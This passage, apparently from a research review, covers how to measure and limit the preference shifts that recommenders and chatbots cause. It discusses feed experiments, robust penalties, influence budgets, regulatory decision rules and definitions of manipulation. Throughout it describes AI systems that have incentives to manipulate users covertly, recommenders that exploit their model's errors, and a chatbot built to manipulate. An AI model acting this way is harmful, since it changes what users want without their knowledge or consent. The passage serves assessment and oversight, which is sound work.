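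Spillovers can hide part of an effect. Suppose a recommender shifts the preferences of the people who use it by 7 points, and hearing from friends who use it adds 3 points when half of them do and 6 when all do. An experiment that gave the recommender to half of the users would show a difference of 7 points, because the friends' influence reaches both groups. Introducing it for everyone would shift preferences by 13 points. Assigning whole towns or groups of friends together would capture more of this influence. The treatment and control groups can also affect each other through the training data. When the recommenders in both arms of an A/B test train on a shared log, as in the example from Merkov and colleagues, the control group's recommender changes too.

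### Experiments on social media feeds

Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academic researchers alter the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed for a random group of users. The samples were about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge and polarisation, on issues and in feelings towards the other party, did not change significantly.

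Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reported a related experiment the same year, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They reduced about 23,000 users' exposure to content from like-minded sources by roughly a third and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

These results make it unlikely that changing a feed for three months has large average effects. They don't rule out an effect from years of ranked feeds, because the participants had already used those feeds and any resulting shift might not reverse within three months.

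A later dispute concerned what the control group had seen. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation the control group saw during the study. Random assignment still made the comparison fair, but it tested a temporary version of the algorithm. An assessor interested in the ordinary version would have to extrapolate, which requires an assumption that the experiment was meant to avoid.

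Experiments on X have found effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign, using a browser extension that didn't require the company's cooperation. Showing people less content hostile to the other party warmed their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more cooled their feelings by about the same amount. The experiment shows that feelings respond to a feed, but ten days is too short to show that the change lasts.

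*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), is the most directly relevant to lasting change. In 2023 they assigned about 5,000 US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of people's political opinions in a conservative direction, including their views on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected which party people identified with.

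Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Researchers who only removed the algorithm would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that it had no influence. For the video service, an experiment that switches off recommendations for current users could also miss most of the induced shift. Assigning new users at random would come closer to the baseline the assessor needs.

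### Chatbot trials with a follow-up

Trials of chatbots can measure change more directly, because researchers can ask people for their views before a conversation, immediately afterwards and again weeks later. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk with a language model that argued against a theory each person had described. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later.

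Effects on political attitudes faded more. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. In the conversations they followed up a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. An assessor who measured attitudes only at the end of a conversation would have overstated the one-month effect by a factor of about 2.5.

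Both trials measured beliefs or attitudes, which may behave differently from a taste for a kind of content. Both also gave the model a persuasive task, whereas a general-purpose assistant may influence people without being told to. The follow-up figures depend on who came back, so if the two groups return at different rates, the analysis needs Lee bounds or something similar. A single conversation is also a poor guide to daily use. If one conversation leaves a shift of 4 points after a month, thirty might leave a much larger shift, or one that is hardly larger if people stop responding to familiar arguments. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign months of use and keep measuring after the use had stopped.

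## How can a penalty on preference shifts allow for a wrong model?

Experiments that last for months are slow, and a service usually has to choose a recommender before it has their results. In the meantime, it can use a learned preference dynamics model and train the recommender to maximise engagement minus a charge for the shift that the model predicts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E(\pi) - \nu\, D(\pi)$$

Here $E$ is the expected engagement under policy $\pi$, $D$ is the estimated induced shift, and $\nu$ is the penalty per unit of shift. Carroll and colleagues trained their penalised recommenders this way, with weights equivalent to $\nu$ = 1/3 for each of their two baselines.

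Their $D$ is engagement minus $V$, the value of the same items under baseline preferences, so with a single baseline the objective equals

$$(1-\nu)\,E + \nu\, V$$

At $\nu$ = 1, the recommender gets credit only for items that users would have valued anyway. Above 1, it would lose points for engagement, so there is little reason to set $\nu$ higher with this measure.

### How training exploits the model's errors

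A recommender can improve its score by shifting preferences less, or by finding slates whose effect the model underestimates. In the earlier example of the planned autoplay feature, preferences shift by half a point for each of the first eight sensational clips. The logs end at eight clips, and two models differ on whether the total shift then levels off or keeps growing.

Suppose that each clip also adds 0.3 to engagement and that $\nu$ = 1. Each of the first eight clips adds more to the penalty than to engagement, but in the model where the effect levels off, later clips add nothing to the penalty. Showing twenty clips then gives an engagement of 6 and a penalty of 4, for a score of 2, so a recommender trained on that model learns to show twenty. If the effect actually continues, the penalty is 10 and the true score is −4, and showing no clips would be best. Maximizing the score has led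 the recommender to choose slates that the logs don't cover.

Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose a service simulates 1,000 candidate recommenders that all truly shift preferences by 4 points, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The candidate with the lowest estimate will appear to shift preferences by only about 0.8 points.

The penalised recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation did not exploit errors in its model much, since its true total score was slightly higher than the model's estimate (15.5 against 15.2). But the simulated users followed simple rules, and the logs covered the relevant slates better than real logs usually would.

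### Charging for the worst plausible shift

A more cautious service would train the recommender against every model that it can't rule out:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\; \left[ E_P(\pi) - \nu\, D_P(\pi) \right]$$

The *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$ contains these dynamics models, including $P$. For each policy, the service finds the model that gives the lowest score, then picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. The penalty for induced shift under the lowest-scoring model is called a *robust penalty*. The method comes from robust control, where the score is usually a reward such as profit. No published study seems to have applied it to a learned model of preference dynamics.

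Here is an invented choice between two policies, with $\nu$ = 1:

| Policy | Engagement | Estimated shift | Range of shifts | Score at the estimate | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 1 to 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2.5 | 2 to 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

The ordinary penalty picks A and the robust penalty picks B. Raising $\nu$ would not make the ordinary penalty pick B, because A has both more engagement and a lower estimated shift. The robust penalty picks B at any $\nu$ above 1/3.

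The choice also has a breakdown value. If the service shrinks both ranges towards their estimates in the same proportion, B remains the better choice until the ranges reach 43 percent of their original width. Reporting this figure would let readers judge how much the choice depends on the size of the uncertainty set.

The example treats engagement as known, but real engagement also depends on the model. If users whose tastes shifted more also clicked more, the extra engagement would offset part of the penalty. The service therefore has to minimise the whole expression rather than combine the highest shift with the lowest engagement.

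According to Grand-Clément (2026) in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, this caution guarantees that the chosen policy's true score is at least as high as its lowest calculated score, with a probability no smaller than the probability that the uncertainty set contains the true model. The guarantee is therefore weak if the set is unlikely to contain the true model.

Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, sort the ways of building such sets into three kinds: limits on a model's parameters, limits on moments such as averages, and limits on the distance from an estimated model. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use a distance. They add up the differences between the estimated and true probabilities of each next state, and show that with $N$ observations of every state and action, the total is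 at most

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\,\ln\frac{|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of missing the truth. With two preference states, two kinds of slate and 1,000 observations of each combination, the chance of becoming keen on a topic could be 5.4 percentage points away from its estimate at 95 percent confidence. With 100,000 observations, the figure falls to half a point.

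This formula covers only sampling error. In the earlier weekly example, half of the users saw a topic, and 20 percent of the exposed users who weren't yet keen became keen. With Tan's Γ at 1.5, hidden confounding could put the true figure anywhere from 16.7 to 25 percent, however large the logs are. The uncertainty set would have to include that whole range and also allow for errors in the choice model.

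### Why the easiest sets to compute are too pessimistic

Operations researchers call this problem a *robust Markov decision process*. It adds an imaginary opponent to an ordinary Markov decision process. The opponent picks the probabilities of each next state from the uncertainty set to make the policy do as badly as possible. Here the states are preference states and the actions are slates. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973. It became an active field in the mid-2000s, with 2005 papers by Garud Iyengar and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

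For a general uncertainty set, even finding the worst model for one fixed policy can be *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément's proof uses a system that earns a reward in only one state. The worst model keeps the system away from that state for as long as possible, subject to a rule that links the transitions out of different states. The longest possible detour visits every other state exactly once before returning. Finding the worst model would therefore show whether a network contains such a tour, which is a well-known hard problem.

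The best policy may also have to depend on the whole history of states and actions, as Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013, because early events can reveal which model is true. For example, a recommender might show a varied slate first and choose later slates according to how the user reacted.

A *rectangular* uncertainty set removes these difficulties by letting the opponent choose the transitions out of each state independently of the others. An analyst can then work backwards from the last step and solve a small problem for each state, as Bruns-Smith does for hidden confounding. The best policy depends only on the current state.

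However, a rectangular set also contains combinations of errors that make no sense. In an invented example, between 10 and 30 percent of users who are not keen on a topic become keen each week, and between 10 and 30 percent of keen users lose interest. The only uncertainty is how changeable people's tastes are, so the two percentages are always equal. Half of all users will therefore be keen in the long run, whatever the true percentage. But being keen and not being keen are different states, so a rectangular set allows 30 percent to become keen while only 10 percent lose interest. The long-run share of keen users could then be as high as 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75 percent or, with the percentages swapped, as low as 25 percent.

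Researchers have therefore looked for sets that keep some links between states but remain easy to compute. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies sets in which the transitions out of many states are mixtures of a few shared factors. If changeable tastes were one such factor, the opponent could not set it differently for keen users and other users. Another kind of set, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits the number of states in which the model may be wrong.

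All these methods assume that the policy can observe the current state. A recommender observes clicks instead of preferences, so it would have to treat each user's click history as the state. The number of possible histories grows so quickly that exact calculation soon becomes impossible.

### One model for both paths

An induced shift is the difference between two preference paths, and errors in the model usually affect both. Suppose that an unknown number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily any content changes people's tastes, and that preferences end at 4 + 2θ under the recommender and at 2 + 3θ under the baseline. An assessor who bounds the paths separately gets 4 to 6 for the recommender and 2 to 5 for the baseline. Subtracting one range from the other gives an induced shift between −1 and 4, so the assessor can't tell whether the shift is positive or negative.

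But the lowest value combines θ = 0 for the recommender with θ = 1 for the baseline, and the same people can't have both. With one θ for both paths,

$$(4 + 2\theta) - (2 + 3\theta) = 2 - \theta$$

so the shift is between 1 and 2. If the assessor's limit were 2.5, the joint bounds would clear the recommender, while the separate bounds would leave the question open.

Petrik and colleagues show that separate bounds can fail badly when a company wants to replace its current policy. In their example, an uncertain part of the system can work in two ways. The new policy returns 11 in one case and −9 in the other, while the current policy returns 10 and −10, so the new policy is better by 1 in both. The usual test compares the new policy's worst result, −9, with the current policy's best result, 10, and rejects the new policy. Even the current policy could fail this test against itself. Similarly,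 in the θ example, separate bounds on the baseline path would give random recommendations an induced shift of −3 to 3 relative to themselves.

The joint calculation is harder. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the worst model for the difference between two policies is NP-hard even with a rectangular set. The same transitions have to make one policy do badly and the other do well, and a choice that helps with one aim may hinder the other.

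The problem becomes tractable if the baseline's transitions are known exactly. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes this, which is reasonable for a company whose data come from the policy it wants to improve. The assumption would be poor for the video service, whose logs come from its own recommender while the baseline is random recommendations. To learn the baseline's transitions, the service would have to show random slates to a small group of users. If their preferences ended at 3.5, θ would be 0.5 and the induced shift 1.5, ignoring sampling error. An assessor who used 3.5 as the baseline value but didn't use it to find θ would still report a range of 0.5 to 2.5 for the shift.

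### Approximations that engineers use

A service with millions of users and a neural network for a model can't search every possible dynamics model. It can train several networks on different samples of the data and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Let $\hat D$ be the average estimated shift, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the networks' estimates, and $\kappa$ the degree of caution. The objective becomes

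$$E - \nu\,(\hat D + \kappa\,\sigma)$$

If the standard deviation is 2 for policy A and 0.25 for policy B, setting $\kappa$ to 2 gives scores of 1 and 3, the same as the robust penalty. But networks trained on the same logs may make the same mistakes, as language-model simulators can. In the autoplay example, networks with the same design might all predict that the effect levels off.

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from logs without new experiments, commonly penalizes uncertainty. *DARLR* (2025), an offline method for recommenders, describes such penalties as a widely accepted way to discourage risky actions and encourage conservative policies. They lower the estimated reward, which for a recommender is usually some form of engagement, to protect the company from overestimating it. A robust penalty on preference shifts instead protects users from a model that underestimates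 the shift.

The two aims can conflict. A model is usually most certain about slates like those in its logs, and the current recommender chose those slates. If that recommender has been shifting people's preferences, a penalty on uncertain engagement favors keeping it.

### Caps on hidden confounding inside recommenders

Robust Deconfounder, which Sihao Ding and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with hidden confounding in ratings. People tend to rate items they like, so a recommender trained on the recorded ratings gets a distorted picture. A standard correction gives each rating a weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the rating would be on record. If an unrecorded factor such as income also affects who rates what, $p$ is wrong. Robust Deconfounder uses the same Γ for every user and item, and allows each weight to lie between

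$$1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \Gamma\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

A rating with a 20 percent chance of being recorded normally has a weight of 5. With Γ = 1.5, its weight can range from 3.7 to 7. The method looks for the weights that make the recommender's prediction error largest, adjusts the recommender to reduce that error, and repeats.

In the simplest version, each weight can vary independently. Since prediction errors are never negative, the worst case gives every rating its highest weight at once. This is too pessimistic in the same way as a rectangular set, and it ignores the requirement that the weights average out correctly over the population.

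A second version applies the principle of joint bounds by comparing the recommender's errors with those of a fixed benchmark model, using the same weights for both. Raising a weight then matters only if the two models differ on that rating, and the recommender can always match the benchmark by copying it.

*PUID* replaces the single Γ with a separate cap for each user-item pair, and tests the idea on three public datasets: Coat (shopping), Yahoo!R3 (music) and KuaiRec (short videos). The recommenders learned from biased ratings, then ranked items with unbiased ratings. The scores below show how often a recommender ranked an item the user liked above one the user disliked, averaged over users. Random guessing would score 0.5. The "doubly robust" methods add a second model that estimates the recommender's errors on missing ratings.

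| Method | Coat | Yahoo!R3 | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting, no allowance for hidden confounding | 0.663 | 0.593 | 0.745 |
| Weighting, one cap | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.757 |
| Weighting, personalised caps | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.766 |
| Doubly robust, no allowance | 0.680 | 0.613 | 0.747 |
| Doubly robust, one cap | 0.683 | 0.609 | 0.764 |
| Doubly robust, personalised caps | 0.684 | 0.618 | 0.768 |

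Personalised caps did better than a single cap in all six comparisons, but by less than 0.01 each time. *PUID* gives no margins of error, so some of these gains could be due to chance. With 80 percent of the training data removed, the single cap did better in three of the six. Removing records at random makes the data scarcer but doesn't make hidden confounding stronger, although *PUID* presents this as a test of stronger hidden confounding.

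A more serious problem is that the formula for the caps raises them where recorded features explain exposure well, although *PUID* argues that hidden confounding should be weaker there. The formula can also produce a cap below 1, which puts the lower limit on a weight above the upper one. In a supporting experiment, adding hidden features always reduced uncertainty about exposure. Additional information does this on average for any data, so the result is not evidence for the formula.

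Robust Deconfounder and *PUID* protect the accuracy of predicted ratings, not users' preferences. A recommender that predicts ratings well despite hidden confounding could still shift what people want, and might do so more effectively. An assessor could reuse the caps on the weights, but would have to apply them to an estimate of the induced shift instead of prediction error.

### A limit instead of a price

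Under any penalty, enough engagement can offset a large preference shift. If policy A had an engagement of 10 instead of 7, its lowest score would be 4, and it would rank above B even under the robust penalty, although it might shift preferences by 6.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose an influence budget that rules out such trades. At each time $t$, let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the average preference state under the system and under a baseline policy. The system must satisfy

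$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \;\text{ for every } t$$

With $\delta_{\max}$ set to 5, policy A would fail if its shift reached 6, regardless of its engagement. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance and both limits open, and report no experiments.

The total $B$ counts a shift once for every step it lasts. A shift of 1 point that persists for 26 weeks uses 26 units, while a shift of 5 points that fades after four weeks uses 20. This makes sense if lasting changes matter more. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, so a system could cause the full 5-point shift in the first week. A limit on speed would have to apply to the change in $\Delta_t$ from one step to the next.

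Averaging can also hide shifts. If the average covers all users, and a recommender moves half of them 10 points towards a topic and the other half 10 points away, $\Delta_t$ is zero. Computing the distance for each user before averaging would avoid this.

Enforcing a budget still requires a good model, since nobody observes $\Delta_t$ directly. A model that understates a shift would let a system exceed its budget unnoticed. To allow for this, a service could require the system to stay within both limits under every model in the uncertainty set.

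### Does caution lead to doing nothing?

Critics can object that planning for the worst case favours inaction. For example, the service might have a third option besides A and B, a policy that recommends at random and has an engagement of 2. If random recommendations are also the baseline, this policy has an induced shift of zero in every model, so its lowest score is 2. The service would still choose B, whose lowest score is 3. But if B's induced shift could be as large as 5 instead of 3, its lowest score would be 1, and the service would choose random recommendations. This would happen more often if the service knew less.

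Kanwal and Tran criticise a related criterion from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction when judged by every preference the person might have. Inaction always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect the criterion would often recommend it in practice.

Petrik and colleagues' method partly solves this problem, because it can keep the baseline's choices where the model is unreliable and use better ones elsewhere, rather than accept or reject a whole policy. They tested the approximate version on simulated customers of a website. With little data, it did significantly better than the usual robust test, while a policy chosen by assuming the model was correct could do much worse than the baseline. The video service might show random political clips but personalise its cooking videos. This helps less if an unrecorded trait such as anxiety makes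 the model unreliable for most topics.

Choosing randomly between policies can also help. Petrik and colleagues describe two possible changes to a policy, each of which gains 1 point under a different one of two models and nothing under the other. Neither change alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of half a point. A service that considered only fixed choices would keep the baseline and miss this gain.

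Another objection is that penalties could freeze people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system would actively do this if it minimised only the distance from initial preferences. If an election campaign would have made someone more interested in politics, such a recommender could lower its penalty by hiding political news from them. Using natural shifts as the baseline removes this incentive, because the baseline moves with the campaign.

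Penalties on uncertainty can have a similar effect even when nobody intends it. *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?* (2025) reports that a recommender's uncertainty was higher in most experiments for users whose interests changed more, and tended to increase as its lists became more diverse. A service that penalised this uncertainty could therefore favour narrow lists, and would have an incentive to keep people's interests predictable. Penalising uncertainty about the induced shift, instead of about the next click, would reduce this risk, though the two kinds of uncertainty may often rise together.

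The penalty will still apply to some harmless changes. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender and is glad of it has moved away from the random baseline, and a larger dataset would only measure that shift more precisely. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because no list of safe shifts can be complete. Kanwal and Tran would vary the baseline instead. For an educational system, they suggest comparing the student's preferences with those a human tutor would have produced. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing path involves harm such as addiction, since it would penalize a system for helping someone stop gambling.

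## When does a range of estimates justify a finding of manipulation?

The assessor finds that the shift exceeds the threshold if the whole range of estimates lies above it, and that it does not if the whole range lies below. If the range includes values on both sides, the finding is undetermined. To allow for sampling error, the assessor applies this rule to the outer ends of the confidence interval.

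In the earlier example of 10,000 users, suppose the threshold is 5 points. If hidden confounding is no stronger than Γ = 1.2 on Tan's scale, the shift is between 9.2 and 21.1 points, which is entirely above the threshold. If Γ could be as high as 1.5, the range is 2.1 to 29.2 points, which includes the threshold, so the finding is undetermined. Because the finding depends on the cap on Γ, the assessor should set the cap in advance.

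Even if the finding is "undetermined", the assessor can still report that the recommender moved people towards the topic, because every value in the range at Γ = 1.5 is positive.

### Acting on an undetermined finding

A regulator with an undetermined finding still has to decide what to do about the recommender. Under a precautionary rule, it restricts the recommender unless the whole range lies below the threshold. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues, supports precaution because nobody has reliable tools for measuring manipulation, so nobody can rule it out. Under a presumption of innocence, the regulator acts only if the whole range lies above the threshold. This presumption is easier to defend when a finding of manipulation leads to a large fine.

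The two rules also give companies different incentives. The service holds the logs and can run experiments that would narrow the range, but a presumption of innocence rewards it for keeping the range wide. Precaution rewards it for narrowing the range, but can also justify restricting almost anything. With no cap on Γ, the range for the 10,000 users runs from −42.5 to +57.5 points, and a range that wide will almost always include values above 5.

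Manski favours a compromise called *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action would have been. The regulator works out the largest regret each action could cause and picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose the range is 2 to 12 points, each point of shift does one unit of harm, and the recommender otherwise gives its users 5 units of benefit. Restricting it removes both the harm and the benefit.

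| Action | Regret if the shift is 2 | Regret if the shift is 12 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Under minimax regret, the regulator would restrict the recommender here. If the range were 0 to 6, the largest regrets would be 5 for restricting it and 1 for leaving it alone, so the regulator would leave it alone. A regulator applying precaution would restrict it in both cases, and one applying a presumption of innocence would restrict it in neither.

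The regulator can do better by restricting the recommender for a random 70 percent of users, which also creates an experiment. The regret is then 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 if the shift is 2, and 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 if the shift is 12.

Minimax regret has drawbacks. Someone has to put harm and benefit on the same scale, and the answer depends only on the ends of the range, however implausible they are. Adding an option that the regulator would reject can also reverse its decision. Suppose the regulator could order the service to promote the recommender more widely, for a gain of 8 units if the shift is 2 and a loss of 10 if the shift is 12. This option has a largest regret of 10, so the regulator rejects it. But adding it raises the largest regret of restricting the recommender from 3 to 8, because restricting forgoes the possible gain of 8. Leaving the recommender alone still has a largest regret of 7, so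 the regulator now prefers that.

Another response is to order a randomised trial, which could narrow the range, whereas more logs would not. Suppose the gains and losses in the table build up evenly over a year, and a three-month trial that restricts a random half of users would reveal the shift exactly. The regret during the trial is then at most 0.5 × 7/4, or about 0.9 units, compared with 3 for restricting everyone all year. If the trial took the whole year, its regret could reach 3.5, and restricting everyone immediately would be better.

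Whichever rule the regulator uses, it should keep its finding about manipulation separate from its decision about how to act. It can restrict a recommender as a precaution and still record that the size of the shift in preferences is undetermined.

### The case for a single best estimate

The three-way rule ignores how likely the different values of Γ are. A Bayesian analyst would express this as a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents beliefs before seeing the data. For the 10,000 users, the whole range of estimates is above 5 points only if Γ is below 1.37. If the analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance of that, the analyst can say, ignoring sampling error, that the shift is at least 80 percent likely to exceed 5 points. This is more useful to a regulator than a finding of "undetermined".

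But a prior over Γ still leaves a range of estimates, because each value of Γ allows a range of shifts. If Γ is equally likely to be 1 or 1.5, the average shift could be anywhere from 8.5 to 22.1 points.

To get one number, the analyst must also assume where in the range the truth lies. Suppose one analyst thinks confounding is equally likely to account for anywhere from 0 to 15 points of the 15-point difference. Her best estimate of the shift is 7.5 points, and she gives the claim a two-in-three chance of being true. Another thinks confounding accounts for 0 to 6 points. His best estimate is 12 points, and he is certain of the claim. In most Bayesian analyses, a large enough sample would make their estimates converge, but here it would not, because the logs contain no information about how much of the difference is confounding.

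Experiments can make a prior much easier to defend. If the service had compared its logs with random slices of traffic for thirty earlier topics, the differences would show how large the bias is likely to be for a similar new topic. Without such evidence, a best estimate mostly reflects the analyst's opinion. The assessor can still publish it, but should put it next to the range and show how it changes under other reasonable priors.

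### The baseline is a choice about values

In the first example of the video service, the shift towards sensational coverage was 12 points compared with users' initial preferences and 7 compared with random recommendations. Suppose it was 3 compared with a chronological feed. With a threshold of 5 points, the verdict depends on the baseline, even if the assessor knows all three figures exactly.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process scores every outcome with one fixed reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions:

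$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The system's action $a_t$ can change both the state of the world $s$ and the preferences $\theta$ by which the person judges that state. A system influences someone if their preferences change over time in a different way than they would have if the system had done nothing.

For Bob, whose rating of conspiracy content went from −100 to +100, the outcome depends on which ratings the system maximises. If it maximises his ratings at each moment, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so influencing him gives a positive total from the third exposure. If it maximises his initial ratings, it does not influence him. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that maximises his initial ratings keeps him one, and draws him back if he changes his mind.

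The mathematics does not determine whether to judge the influence by Bob's original preferences or his changed ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence with the same structure can seem desirable in a different story, such as one about a student who hates piano lessons at first and is later glad to have taken them.

They compare eight rules for what a system should maximise, and find a problem with each:

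| What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's ratings at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| The final self's ratings of everything | Ignores any earlier objections |
| The initial self's ratings of everything | Can lock in old preferences |
| Ratings by the self that would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
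| Ratings at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |
| Ratings of the next step only | Can still favour influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Ratings by one privileged version of the person | Someone has to choose that version |
| Improvements over inaction that every possible self accepts | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

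Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either risk undesirable influence or are too risk-averse. Their analysis already assumes the preference dynamics are known, so a better model of them would not solve the problem. They use small invented cases, which show that each rule can fail but not how often it would fail on a real service.

An assessor must also decide which preferences count. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Someone might click on more lurid clips while still wanting to be a person who follows the news seriously. Assessors can ask about such wishes in a survey, but asking can change the answer. In an experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about survival rates instead of the equivalent death rates.

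### Which parts of manipulation a shift can reveal

A large shift in preferences need not involve manipulation. For example, a chatbot might change what thousands of people want in a house by accurately explaining flood risk. Hiding a fee could be manipulative even if it changed the choices of only 1 percent of a chatbot's customers.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four concepts on which definitions of manipulation depend. Its own definition leaves out harm and covers a system that acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly.

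A system has an incentive to change people if doing so improves its score in training. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for the law, gives the example of a recommender that benefits from making its users more predictable. An assessor can use a preference dynamics model to check whether engagement rises when preferences shift, which the size of the shift alone does not show.

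In this framework, a system has intent if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require a humanlike mind. A shift in preferences that appears across many users, always in the direction that raises engagement, is weak evidence of intent, since side effects can also be systematic.

Estimates of the shift can't show whether the influence was covert, because clicks do not show whether users understood how the system was influencing them. An experiment could explain the influence to some users and compare their shift with that of users who weren't told. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) does this with chatbots, testing whether an interface that discloses manipulation reduces the shift in people's beliefs. The study uses a model built to manipulate, whereas someone assessing a deployed system has to find out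 whether it has a hidden objective at all.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* calls this requirement too strict, because clear cases are often not covert. For instance, someone can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

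Harm depends on whether the new preferences, or what people do because of them, make anyone worse off. The estimate measures how many people's preferences changed or by how much, so the assessor needs separate evidence about the consequences.

### Can behaviour prove intent?

An assessor might try to infer a system's intent from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much such observations can establish. The paper assumes that an AI system picks the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of actions in the observed environment. Observers see the system's actions and the resulting utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, but not the internal model, and they want to predict what the system would choose in a different environment.

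In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and doctors want to use it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Under one possible internal model, the AI would expect A to succeed 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. Under another, it would expect A to succeed 40 percent of the time and B 80 percent. Both models fit the data perfectly, so observers cannot tell which treatment the AI would prefer. The data show only that it would expect A's success rate to be between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than B's.

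Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can rule out an action if its highest possible utility in the new environment is below the lowest possible utility of an alternative. If the environment changes in an unspecified way, they can't rule out any action. Data from several environments can narrow the ranges of possible utility.

These results concern other problems but can be adapted to preference shifts. One test of intent is whether the recommender would still choose sensational slates if slates could not change anyone's preferences. In an invented example, a sensational slate leaves 70 percent of users' preferences unchanged and has an average utility of 0.5 among them. For the other 30 percent, its average utility with fixed preferences could be anything from 0 to 1. Its overall utility with fixed preferences is therefore between 0.35 and 0.65. A sober slate changes nobody's preferences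 and has a utility of 0.55, which falls within that range, so the test is inconclusive.

Under Bellot and colleagues' assumptions, this test can never prove intent using logs from one environment. The range for each slate always includes its average utility in the logs, so observers can't rule out that the slate with the highest utility in the logs would also be the best with fixed preferences. A more promising test is to retrain the recommender on simulated users whose preferences cannot change and see whether it chooses different slates, though the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

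Bellot and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fairness: behaviour alone can never show that a system intends to be unfair to a group. They find that behaviour says more about the harm a system expects to cause, meaning how often people would have been better off with a default action. Suppose a default slate would satisfy 80 percent of users and the chosen slate satisfies 60 percent. Then 20 to 40 percent of users would have been satisfied with the default but are not satisfied now. (The formula printed in the paper gives 40 to 60 percent, which cannot be right, because only 40 percent are dissatisfied with the chosen slate.)

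All these bounds require observers to know something about what the system maximises. A company can usually provide the reward it used in training, which is more direct evidence of an incentive than any pattern in the logs.

### What EU law requires

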